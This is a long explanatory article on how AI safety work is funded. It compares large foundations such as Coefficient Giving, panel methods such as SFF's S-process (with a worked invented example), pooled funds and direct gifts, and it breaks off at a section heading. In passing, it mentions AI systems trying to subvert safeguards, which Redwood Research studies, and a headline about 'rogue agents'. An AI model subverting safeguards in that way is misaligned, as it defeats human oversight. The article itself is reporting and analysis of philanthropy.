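# How AI safety is funded: foundations, donor persuasion and direct giving compared

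## What is AI safety philanthropy, and how does a donor's money reach the work?

AI safety philanthropy is private giving for technical research, policy work and training that aim to reduce severe harm from advanced AI systems. AI companies run their own safety teams and several governments have set up institutes, but philanthropy pays for most of the work done elsewhere. Most of the money comes from a few fortunes. The largest belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

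### What the money buys

A donor's money mostly buys people's time. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an essay on the Long-Term Future Fund (a maker of small grants that closed in August 2026), estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years, divided between people changing careers and independent researchers. Established groups can cost far more per head, because they compete for scarce talent and need computing power for their experiments. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes encouraging grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Coefficient's staff had recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep AI systems under control even when they try to subvert the safeguards. They had also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation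 under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend.

Other grants are tiny. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging just under $3,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

Some of the money pays for tools, data and research that other people use. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists several examples from the organisation's own grants: Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on new models before release; Epoch AI's public data on computing and model trends; and research at think tanks such as RAND on protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI system) from theft. It also lists MATS, a research training programme, which reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.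 That figure has no comparison group, so a donor can't tell from it how many of those alumni would have entered the field anyway.

### Why companies and governments leave gaps

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave Smith (2026) the usual case for AI safety philanthropy in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He argued that governments move too slowly to build guardrails for AI and that nobody should want the companies to regulate themselves. Government safety institutes exist but have struggled to keep staff. In the meantime, philanthropy can pay for public goods, which benefit everyone but which no single buyer has much reason to fund. Epoch AI's data is a fair example, since there is little commercial incentive to collect it. Tuna emphasizes competition instead. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, she pointed to the hundreds of billions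 of dollars going into more capable AI and said that managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries.

These are funders' arguments for their own role, and the gap they describe changes over time. Theorem, a Coefficient grantee that develops ways to prove AI-written code correct, began as a research nonprofit and is now a start-up with investors. The UK AI Security Institute has taken up the kind of control research that Redwood pioneered with philanthropic money. In both cases, donors paid for the early years and others were willing to pay later. The evidence fits this pattern better than the broader claim that only philanthropy will ever fund such work.

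### Different routes for the same $1 million

A donor with $1 million for AI safety can hand it to a staffed foundation, put it through a panel or a pooled fund, give it directly, or pay for a donor adviser's work.

In a staffed foundation, employees choose the grants. At Coefficient, a grantmaker finds and investigates a grant, and typically one other person must actively sign it off. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, then supplies most of the money, though it sometimes passes on opportunities that Coefficient's staff rate highly. Coefficient promises a decision within three months on its open calls for training programmes and events. It can move much faster, and approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute 12 days after the first conversation. Manifund lists no fee on the grants, but making them requires staff, about 75 full-time equivalents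 on AI safety by Manifund's estimate, and grants are delayed when there are too few of them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that when one fewer grantmaker is hired, the money that person would have granted usually stays in an account for another year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn, uses a panel of part-time evaluators. They state how much each additional dollar to an applicant is worth, and software turns their answers into recommended grants. Applications for SFF's main 2026 round closed on April 22, and the recommendations came out more than five months later, on September 30. SFF also has a faster track for urgent cases. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026 with a similar method, charges 3 per cent for the platform and 2 per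 cent for the evaluators on top of the grants. If a donor's $1 million must also cover these fees, about $952,000 reaches the applicants.

Pooled funds combine money from several donors and let the fund's managers decide what to support. One example is the Astralis Foundation, which draws on more than a dozen donors. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth about $10 million, the foundation promises applicants a reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

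With a direct gift, the donor chooses an organisation or researcher and pays them directly. No fund takes a percentage, and the donor can take as long as they like to decide. They either check the recipient themselves, which takes time, or accept a higher chance of a poor choice. Public platforms make recipients easier to find. On Manifund's site, applicants post proposals for anyone to read, and grants can go out within days.

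On the last route, the whole $1 million goes into the operating budget of a donor adviser, and none of it reaches a researcher. It pays staff to find wealthy donors, investigate options for them and recommend gifts. Longview Philanthropy, the best-known specialist, has 37 staff, directed more than $75 million across all its causes in 2025, and advises people who give at least $1 million a year. Coefficient does similar work for more than 20 AI safety donors, and its minimum is $250,000 a year. Clients decide which gifts to make and when, and Coefficient will build a portfolio for them each quarter or each year. Funding an adviser makes sense only if its clients give enough extra, to good enough recipients, to make up for the money spent on advice.

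### Some basic concepts

Funders call the "extra" part of a gift or result the *counterfactual share*, meaning the part that would not have happened without the action getting the credit. If an adviser's client gives $10 million but would have given $7 million unprompted, the adviser's counterfactual share is 30 per cent.

*Displacement*, often called funging in the field, happens when one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same recipient. A $1 million gift to a lab adds only $400,000 if a foundation responds by cutting its planned grant by $600,000. A gift can also lead another donor to give more. Many of Coefficient's grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, so Coefficient reports that a dollar from someone else can lead Good Ventures to give about a dollar more.

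A *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. For Coefficient's global health teams, each dollar must produce 1,000 of the units they use to measure benefits, according to a passage in Zvi's *Giving Tuesday* (2026). The bar explains how a good organisation can be short of money while a large funder has plenty. In Muehlhauser's account, a group may be able to use more money well and still fall below Coefficient's bar for the next dollar. It may also be waiting for a staff member to review its file.

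The remaining terms are legal ones that limit what the money can do. US law lets donors deduct gifts to a *501(c)(3)* organisation from their taxable income but limits how much the organisation may lobby, so a lab that publishes safety research would normally take this form. Gifts to a *501(c)(4)* are not deductible, but the organisation may lobby freely, which suits a group that mainly works to get an AI bill through Congress. A *donor-advised fund* is an account at a charity. Donors take the deduction when they put money in and recommend grants later, with no deadline. An engineer who sells shares this year can put $1 million into one, claim the deduction now and spend five years choosing recipients. Forbes India reported that Tuna and Moskovitz hold money in donor-advised funds in addition to roughly $10 billion in Good Ventures.

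### How much money there is

Early figures show how small the field was. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two research institutes, then $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017, which it called a very loose guess, and a figure of about $9 million for that year also circulates. A single gift of $1 million, which Tuna and Moskovitz made about a decade ago to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, equaled nearly a third of the field's 2015 spending.

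Coefficient alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. The field's listed funding has grown well over a hundredfold since 2017. This comparison is rough because AI Impacts counted money when organisations spent it and included company researchers, while the recent totals count what donors give or promise.

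Coefficient estimated in 2025 that philanthropy for climate change, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the $168 million from the field's largest funder. Coefficient presumably used a wider definition of the field for one figure than for the other, so a total is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes.

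Government and company money is even harder to add up. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Philanthropies back it too, so the fund mixes government, company and philanthropic money. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and NSF are offering university teams awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work through the AI Forge programme. Companies often give in kind. Nvidia has promised UK researchers computing that it values at $250 million over five years, and Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits per grant. What AI companies spend on their own safety teams is extra. AI Impacts could only guess at that amount in 2017,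 by estimating how much time researchers spent on safety and assuming that each cost $300,000 a year.

Manifund's table is the best single source on philanthropy itself. This section uses the version from November 1, 2026, in which nearly every figure for 2026 is an estimate, a target or an extrapolation.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
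| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Public grant lists for 2025; a staff member's forecast for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of its AI grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A staff member's figure; a target from a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | The 2026 figure is a ceiling and covers causes besides AI |
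| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M | A target; more than $60M mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published totals, all causes; three small 2026 rounds still to come |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | An estimate for 2025; private communication for 2026 |
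| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | An announced programme for 2025; an estimate for 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Extrapolated from grants up to November 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Berlin) | not listed | about $10M | Estimated from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Platform records, extrapolated for 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Grant database for 2025; the old fund's remaining money for 2026 |
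| Total of the rows | $566M | $1,852M | |

Some dollars are counted twice. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes part of its grants through Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund put most of its last money into Lightcone Commons, Coefficient supports BlueDot, and Astralis ran its $10 million call with Macroscopic. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round and pledged about $5 million to the first round at Lightcone, and some of that money may also be included in Coefficient's billion. If all these overlaps were complete, they would add up to roughly $60 million, a little over 3 per cent of the 2026 total, which supports Manifund's view that double counting doesn't change the big picture.

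The weak estimates matter more because they affect how dependent the field appears to be on one funder. Coefficient's share of the listed total falls from 72 per cent in 2025 to an expected 54 per cent in 2026, but much of that drop comes from the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. Without that row, Coefficient's 2026 share is 62 per cent. Longview's row is also uncertain. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed it at about $350 million for 2026, and restoring that figure would lower Coefficient's share from 54 to 50 per cent.

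Coefficient's own numbers are no more reliable. The $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general and excludes any grants Coefficient hasn't made public. For 2026, Berger expects Coefficient to give away $2 billion across all its causes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that about half of that is a one-off sum for global health charities, which leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including AI, biosecurity and farm animals. That doesn't leave room for a full $1 billion on AI alone. Most likely, the AI figure counts multi-year commitments in the year Coefficient makes them, even though some of the money is paid out later.

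A rough headcount check supports the same conclusion. At ten person-years per $1 million, $1.85 billion would employ more than 18,000 people for a year. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022, and even several times that number would be far below 18,000. Much of the 2026 money must therefore be going to computing, higher pay and work in later years.

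The table also misses some smaller funders. Manifund leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which made $7 million of grants in 2025. General foundations that occasionally give to AI safety are missing too, such as the Packard Foundation, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grants total $450,000 over two years. Adding these would barely change Coefficient's share. That share differs from Moskovitz and Tuna's because Coefficient also directs other donors' money, which Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a philanthropy research centre, came to more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025. The couple's money also reaches AI safety through SFF and Lightcone. On any of these counts, Coefficient still decides where about half or more of the listed money goes.

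## How do large foundations choose what to fund?

Manifund counts 217 staff at Coefficient Giving, 43 of whom work on grants in teams that focus on AI. Those 43 people direct about half or more of the field's listed money, so their methods affect almost everyone who works on AI safety outside a company or government.

### From first contact to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages as of spring 2026. First, a grant investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who can object before anyone asks the applicant for detailed plans. Teams often skip the note for proposals from an open call and for renewals of about the same size.

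In the second stage, the investigator asks what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how they would use grants of different sizes. The investigator asks about sizes because the foundation applies its funding bar to each additional dollar, and a single budget total doesn't show what the last $200,000 would buy. A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator then argues for the grant in a longer write-up, and managers and senior leaders decide, often within one or two weeks.

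The real decision happens at that third stage, "conditional approval". Over 99.5 per cent of the grants that pass it are funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. Legally, the money must still come from elsewhere. Coefficient's staff usually recommend the grant to an outside organisation, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where Coefficient has donor-advised funds, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. That organisation does its own legal checks and pays. Since it almost never refuses at this point, Good Ventures' preferences probably matter earlier, when the staff choose which grants to propose to it.

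In 2024, the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for individuals and US nonprofits, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving doesn't ask most grantees for a formal written report after paying a grant, unless the law requires one. The investigator checks in by phone or with a form, often every six months. When a grant is up for renewal, Coefficient investigates again, focusing on progress. It has long taken this hands-off approach. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that many of its favourite grants went to outstanding people with no strings attached, because grantees usually know their work better than the funder does. This saves grantees time, but much of what Coefficient learns about results stays in calls and internal notes.

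Investigators often know the people they fund. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in a policy that its investigators have close ties to other funders and grantees, and it requires each investigator to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict. The field is so small that a rule against all such ties would exclude most of the people who understand the work.

### Finding founders

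So far this is mostly *passive* grantmaking, in which staff judge proposals that come to them. In *active* grantmaking, staff decide what the field lacks and look for someone to build it.

Foundation staff sometimes help shape the proposals they fund. Jake Mendel, who joined Coefficient's technical safety team in 2024, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) describes how the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged Gross and his colleague Rajashree Agrawal to plan something larger and gave them $1 million, and they went on to found Theorem, a start-up that verifies AI-written code. The founders told him they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant, which is decent evidence that it changed what they did. Theorem later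 raised money at a high valuation, which shows that investors like the company but is only weak evidence that it makes AI safer.

Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, says the team identifies a gap, outlines an organisation that could fill it, recruits a founder and helps them start. The team wants, among other things, a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialist outside auditors, and technology for verifying agreements on AI. Granting a dollar this way takes far more staff time than granting one through a renewal or an application, so the team closed one of its open calls to free up time. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser advertised for recruiters to headhunt founders.

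Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, uses a public call to find projects to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of grant: $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9–18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to scale one. Applicants for the smallest grants don't need to have set up an organisation. Promising candidates submit a proposal, and the strongest can go straight to a short pitch meeting. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* also describes talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

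Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission. Software discards those that appear AI-generated or have no direct link to catastrophic risks from AI. This saves staff time but could reject a submission from a good founder who used a chatbot to polish the writing.

### Larger grants and faster decisions

Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled in 2025, and it expects them to nearly triple in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Its staff's expectations had risen quickly during the spring. In March, Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time on new organisations that would only absorb large sums later. By May, Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures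 that year.

Much of the increase comes from larger grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Epoch AI's renewal is $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. Staff also shortened investigations and cut approval steps, so a grant now typically needs only one extra sign-off.

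Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution shows how a funder can limit some of the risk of a very large grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. The base includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. Resolution was a new organisation, but its founders had experience from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment.

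A smaller grant, which Coefficient approved in 12 days, pays for Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI engineers and researchers (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*).

Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because its staff think AI may transform society within a few years. They also expect many new donors, and want organisations to be large enough to use that money when it arrives. The first reason is stronger, because hiring and planning take months however much money a group has. But speed leaves less time to discover problems, and with larger grants, mistakes can waste more money. Resolution's grant is nearly as large as everything Coefficient committed to this portfolio in 2024. It's too early to know whether the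 quick decisions were worse than the slow ones.

### Is the shortage one of grantmakers or of money?

Coefficient Giving's staff have argued for some time that they have plenty of money but too few people. In a spring 2026 hiring notice, the organization called its biggest bottleneck "people, not funding" and said its average grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year. Muehlhauser, recruiting at about the same time, told applicants for the AI teams that they would likely direct more than $30 million in their first year.

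The best evidence comes from the technical safety team, which tripled in size in about a year while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. (Berger's letter gives slightly different totals, $46 million and $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants.) Mendel reported that the team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If the team is right, it wasn't yet running out of good projects, and more staff would have found more.

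One of Mendel's colleagues at Coefficient commented on his post to explain how an extra grantmaker makes a difference. Mendel knew much more than the colleague about theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The colleague thought Coefficient would have made fewer and weaker grants in both areas without him. This explanation is more convincing than the totals because it identifies work that the existing staff couldn't judge well.

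The claim about impact per dollar is much weaker. The people who chose the grants also judged them within a year, before most of the research could have produced results. Mendel was writing to attract applicants, and he gave no scores or method that an outsider could check. A better test would have outside researchers rate grants from both years without knowing which year each came from.

Even the growth in dollars has several possible causes. In Coefficient Giving's letter, Berger credits a detailed call for proposals and says that better AI had made safety experiments easier. The team also changed its approval process for that call. Berger says the field's main bottlenecks by early 2025 were funding and talent, which seems to conflict with the claim that funding isn't the problem. A staff shortage could explain why staff and grants tripled together, but so could a decision by Coefficient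 to spend more and hire people to do it.

Funding growth like that in 2026 doesn't require a proportional increase in staff, because a $160 million grant doesn't need 50 times as much investigation as a $3 million one. Staff time limits the number of grants more than the total amount spent. Existing grantees can get much larger grants fairly easily, but the shortage of staff time probably does most harm to new and small organisations, which need more attention per dollar.

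Scott, who has sometimes worked as an evaluator for SFF, objected in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each put another $10 million to good use. SFF's part-time evaluators spend a month or two finding groups like these and move millions of dollars to them. Scott asked why, if this works, Coefficient can't do it too.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups individually. Besides the funding bar and the queue for review, he mentioned that some grantees want a wider mix of funders and that Coefficient can't re-examine every group each time it finds a use for more money. He also knew of private information that made him less keen on some of SFF's choices. He expected new staff on his team to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which takes more knowledge of the field than answering applications.

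This is a reasonable reply, but it narrows the original claim. The scarce people are mainly those who can work out what's missing and start an organisation. Picking a good existing group is easier, so an outside donor doesn't have to wait for Coefficient to hire. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each applicant. Sharing even part of this would help, because donors can't easily distinguish a group that Coefficient has doubts about from one it hasn't had time to review.

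Mendel says that fewer people apply for grantmaking jobs at Coefficient than outsiders imagine, because the team wants people who could succeed as researchers and most of them would rather do research. When he got his own offer, he was the only candidate left. He worries that a much lower hiring bar would do long-term damage, but concedes that Coefficient may have set the bar in the wrong place. Muehlhauser says that some jobs suit new graduates, but that the team also needs experienced managers to supervise them. Campos and Schiff, in their book chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, also find that grantmakers with strong technical skills are hard to hire and keep.

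Funders are partly responsible for the shortage of grantmakers. In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, three people at a writing residency say that outsiders struggle to learn grantmaking because grantmakers' reasoning sits in private documents, whereas AI policy research is mostly public. One of them compares the hiring process to a test of cultural assimilation. Coefficient has started to train people itself. In MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* placement, participants investigate grants and pitch neglected work to possible grantees, with Mendel as mentor.

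In September 2026 Coefficient still said staff time was its main constraint. By mid-October, after a hiring round, its careers page listed no open roles, according to Manifund. This suggests that a lack of applicants isn't the only constraint, though Coefficient's claim could still be true, since a team may need time to absorb new recruits.

### Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, relies on calls for academic proposals. It publishes a research topic and a deadline, then compares the applications it receives. Schmidt Sciences' first AI safety programme shared $10 million among 27 projects in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each, according to Manifund. In 2026 the foundation ran three calls, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and safety among multiple AI agents. Google DeepMind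 and several other funders joined the multi-agent call, which offers up to $1 million per project over one or two years.

When a call for proposals has a deadline, the same judges consider all the applications together, and researchers need no prior contact with the staff. This also suits universities, where researchers are used to applying for money this way. But decisions can take a long time. Two of the 2026 calls closed in May with decisions due that summer, and by November 1 Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners. The head of the programme had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. A call also can't easily create an organisation that nobody has proposed, and the ability to do that is the main attraction of Coefficient's active work.

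The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can spend from an endowment. *Longtermist Funders*, a thinly sourced wiki page, puts one gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, at $665 million. With an endowment that large, FLI doesn't need a donor's approval for each grant, but it also doesn't have to spend the money quickly. The eight grants it lists for 2025 total $7.08 million, about 1 per cent of that gift. The largest were $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million for IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI.

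In 2015 FLI gave a similar total to 37 projects, according to *Longtermist Funders*. Today it turns away unsolicited requests, and its only open programme supports people who make online content about AI safety. It has paused its PhD fellowship while staff reassess it. A researcher seeking money for a technical project therefore has little chance of getting it from FLI at the moment. FLI also runs campaigns, such as the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

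### What the grants have achieved

Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that some early grants were now old enough to show material signs of impact. The best-supported examples are tests and data that other people chose to use. Coefficient paid for Cybench and supported LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to check whether a model could help someone cause biological harm before the model is released. Epoch AI's data appears in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and the UK government and major newspapers cite it. Use by outsiders is better evidence than a funder's own opinion. It shows that the work is useful, but it can't show how much safer anyone is as a result.

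Training programmes are harder to judge. Coefficient first gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 people in each. Few funders would have noticed it at the start, so the early grant may well have been decisive. The later results are less clear, because MATS accepts only 4–7 per cent of applicants, and people that strong often have other ways into the field. (In the same Coefficient Giving letter that tells this story, Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS in December 2025.)

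BlueDot had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, including some who now work at the United Nations and the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving lists this among its successes, but the figure includes everyone who took a course, whatever they did afterwards. Coefficient evidently trusts BlueDot's judgement, since it handed BlueDot its own career-transition grant programme in September 2026.

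The closest thing to an outside evaluation is the chapter by Campos and Schiff, a history and critique that doesn't try to measure returns. They explain that measurement is hard because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented, and even if the world stays safe, it's difficult to credit any particular project. Funders therefore rely on indirect signs of progress instead, and which signs they count depends on what they already believe about AI.

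Critics point to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, from the company's early years as a nonprofit, and say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous race. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. But by the first argument, if a grant does little harm because someone else would have paid, Coefficient must also take less credit for any successful grantee that others would have funded.

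Outsiders can check less of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking than they once could. In a note added to *Our Grantmaking So Far*, staff say they no longer write in detail about every grant. The public database is also incomplete. Manifund's November 1 bulletin found about $287 million listed for 2026 in the two funds that cover AI, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The Resolution grant, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, was missing more than three months after it was announced. Some delay is normal because staff add grants retrospectively, but until they do, outsiders can't properly assess the fastest expansion in Coefficient's history.

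### One funder's priorities and the field's

The more Coefficient spends, the more its opinions matter to people who need funding. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay from July 2026, argues that concentration should be judged by a funder's size relative to others and by how much grantees rely on it. The essay says Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. That was roughly right for 2025 but is less true for 2026, when Longview and the OpenAI Foundation may each give a fifth or a quarter as much as Coefficient. Reliance is the more serious problem. Resolution is starting with Coefficient as its only funder, so for now Coefficient's staff can decide whether Resolution keeps going.

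A single funder can shape a field without trying, because its staff approve what they understand, as the story of Mendel and interpretability shows, and researchers learn which proposals do well. After three calls with Coefficient, one critic wrote in a comment on Mendel's post that most of its grantmakers lacked a deep understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. The critic added that conversations rarely correct this, because most people who talk to a grantmaker want money for something specific. The critic still thought Coefficient could fund work on these problems, and suggested hiring someone who understood them or giving experienced researchers their own budgets.

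Mendel wrote in his post that if Coefficient isn't doing something you'd like to see, the likely reason is that nobody there has the time or expertise to assess it. That may be true, but the researchers affected still go without funding. When one funder dominates, the whole field neglects the areas that funder's staff don't know well.

In a 2025 article, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on its own view that better AI was making technical safety work more valuable. It said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making some of those grants in the meantime. Coefficient also acknowledged that funding is concentrated in itself and Good Ventures, that others could correct their blind spots, and that some groups, including certain conservative policy organisations, aren't a good fit for Good Ventures.

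Campos and Schiff raise a different worry. AI safety funders and AI company leaders share friends and history, which could make funders reluctant to support work that the companies would see as hostile. Coefficient has a rule meant to limit financial conflicts of interest, though it can't do much about friendships. When Coefficient invests in AI companies for charitable reasons, it and Good Ventures by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit from policies their grantees promote.

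In Coefficient Giving's letter, Berger answers the broader charge by urging funders to stay humble. He warns them against thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. The traditional safeguard was to support anything that met the bar for funding, whether or not it fitted the staff's own strategy. Active grantmaking weakens that safeguard because the staff choose the problem and then look for a founder. Berger recognizes the tension and wants both approaches. Tailwind at least lets founders pitch ideas that aren't on Coefficient's list.

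A broader objection is that private donors bypass the democratic institutions that made their fortunes possible. According to The Next Web, Berger answered that Coefficient does fund work in the United States, but that domestic causes are already comparatively well served. This answer explains where the money goes but doesn't address why a few donors and their staff should decide.

Having more foundations would help most if their advisers thought differently from one another, but so far there is a lot of overlap. The advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme includes Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient until 2025, and Percy Liang, whose Cybench project Coefficient funded. Both are obvious people to ask, but they belong to the same small circle, and a researcher whose ideas Coefficient has turned down may meet similar doubts at the next foundation.

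## How do panels, pooled funds and regrantors divide money?

A project that Coefficient's staff turn down may still get money from a panel, pooled fund or regrantor that judges it differently. By Manifund's estimates, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Lightcone Commons and four smaller funders of these kinds will give about $170 million in 2026, before subtracting overlaps.

### The S-process step by step

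The S in S-process stands for "simulation". Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka built the method around an app in which evaluators and funders can see how the grants would change if they changed their minds, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains in *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

A round starts when the funders choose the evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. Each evaluator skims every eligible application and studies some closely. For each applicant they might fund, they draw a curve showing how much good one more dollar would do if the applicant had already received $0, $100,000, $500,000 and so on. The curves slope downwards because organisations normally spend their first money on their best ideas. In a 2021 round, evaluators drew each curve by setting three things: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be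 useless, and how sharply the line between those points bends. They then met to argue over their curves and revised them.

The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). A funder might strongly want one evaluator to direct the first $1 million but prefer that another direct the fifth million. These curves set the evaluators' budgets, which aren't final or known to anyone until the round ends.

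Software then spends the evaluators' budgets in turns, $1,000 at a time in the 2021 version. Each turn's money goes to the applicant that evaluator values most, given what the other evaluators have already contributed. Finally, the funders review the result, adjust it if they want to, and decide what to pay.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator called Ruth has $600,000 to divide between applicants X and Y. She thinks X's first dollar is worth 10 units of good, falling evenly to 0 at $1 million. Y's first dollar is worth 6, falling evenly to 0 at $600,000. Once X has received *x* dollars and Y has received *y*, the next dollar is worth:

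- 10 − *x*/100,000 if it goes to X
- 6 − *y*/100,000 if it goes to Y

X gets the first $400,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 6 units of good. At that point the next dollar is worth the same at X and Y, so they share the remaining $200,000 equally. X ends up with $500,000 and Y with $100,000, and one more dollar would be worth 5 units at either. By Ruth's figures, this division produces 4.3 million units of good, compared with 4.2 million from giving everything to X and 3.9 million from an equal split.

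Omar then joins with $300,000 and wants to fund only X. His gifts lower the value Ruth places on the next dollar to X, so she moves some of her money to Y. X ends up with $650,000 and Y with $250,000, and Ruth values the next dollar to either at 3.5. Y gains $150,000, half of what Omar spent, even though he gave it nothing. This is displacement, but here it is visible and follows a known rule.

Doubling all of Ruth's numbers wouldn't change her grants, because the software only compares her values with one another. But if Omar had other uses for his money, she could understate her enthusiasm for X and leave him to fund more of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator in four SFF rounds, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the method a little. He says that anyone who tried would be obvious and that SFF shuts such people out.

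Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate too. A group might be able to use $200,000 well and have no use for more. If an evaluator draws the value of additional funding as a straight line falling from 10 to 0 at $200,000, and the round stops funding at a value of 5, the group gets only $100,000. If it persuades the evaluator that it could use $400,000, it gets the full $200,000. A careful evaluator can correct for this by drawing a curve instead of a straight line, but that takes skill and time.

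### One enthusiast is enough

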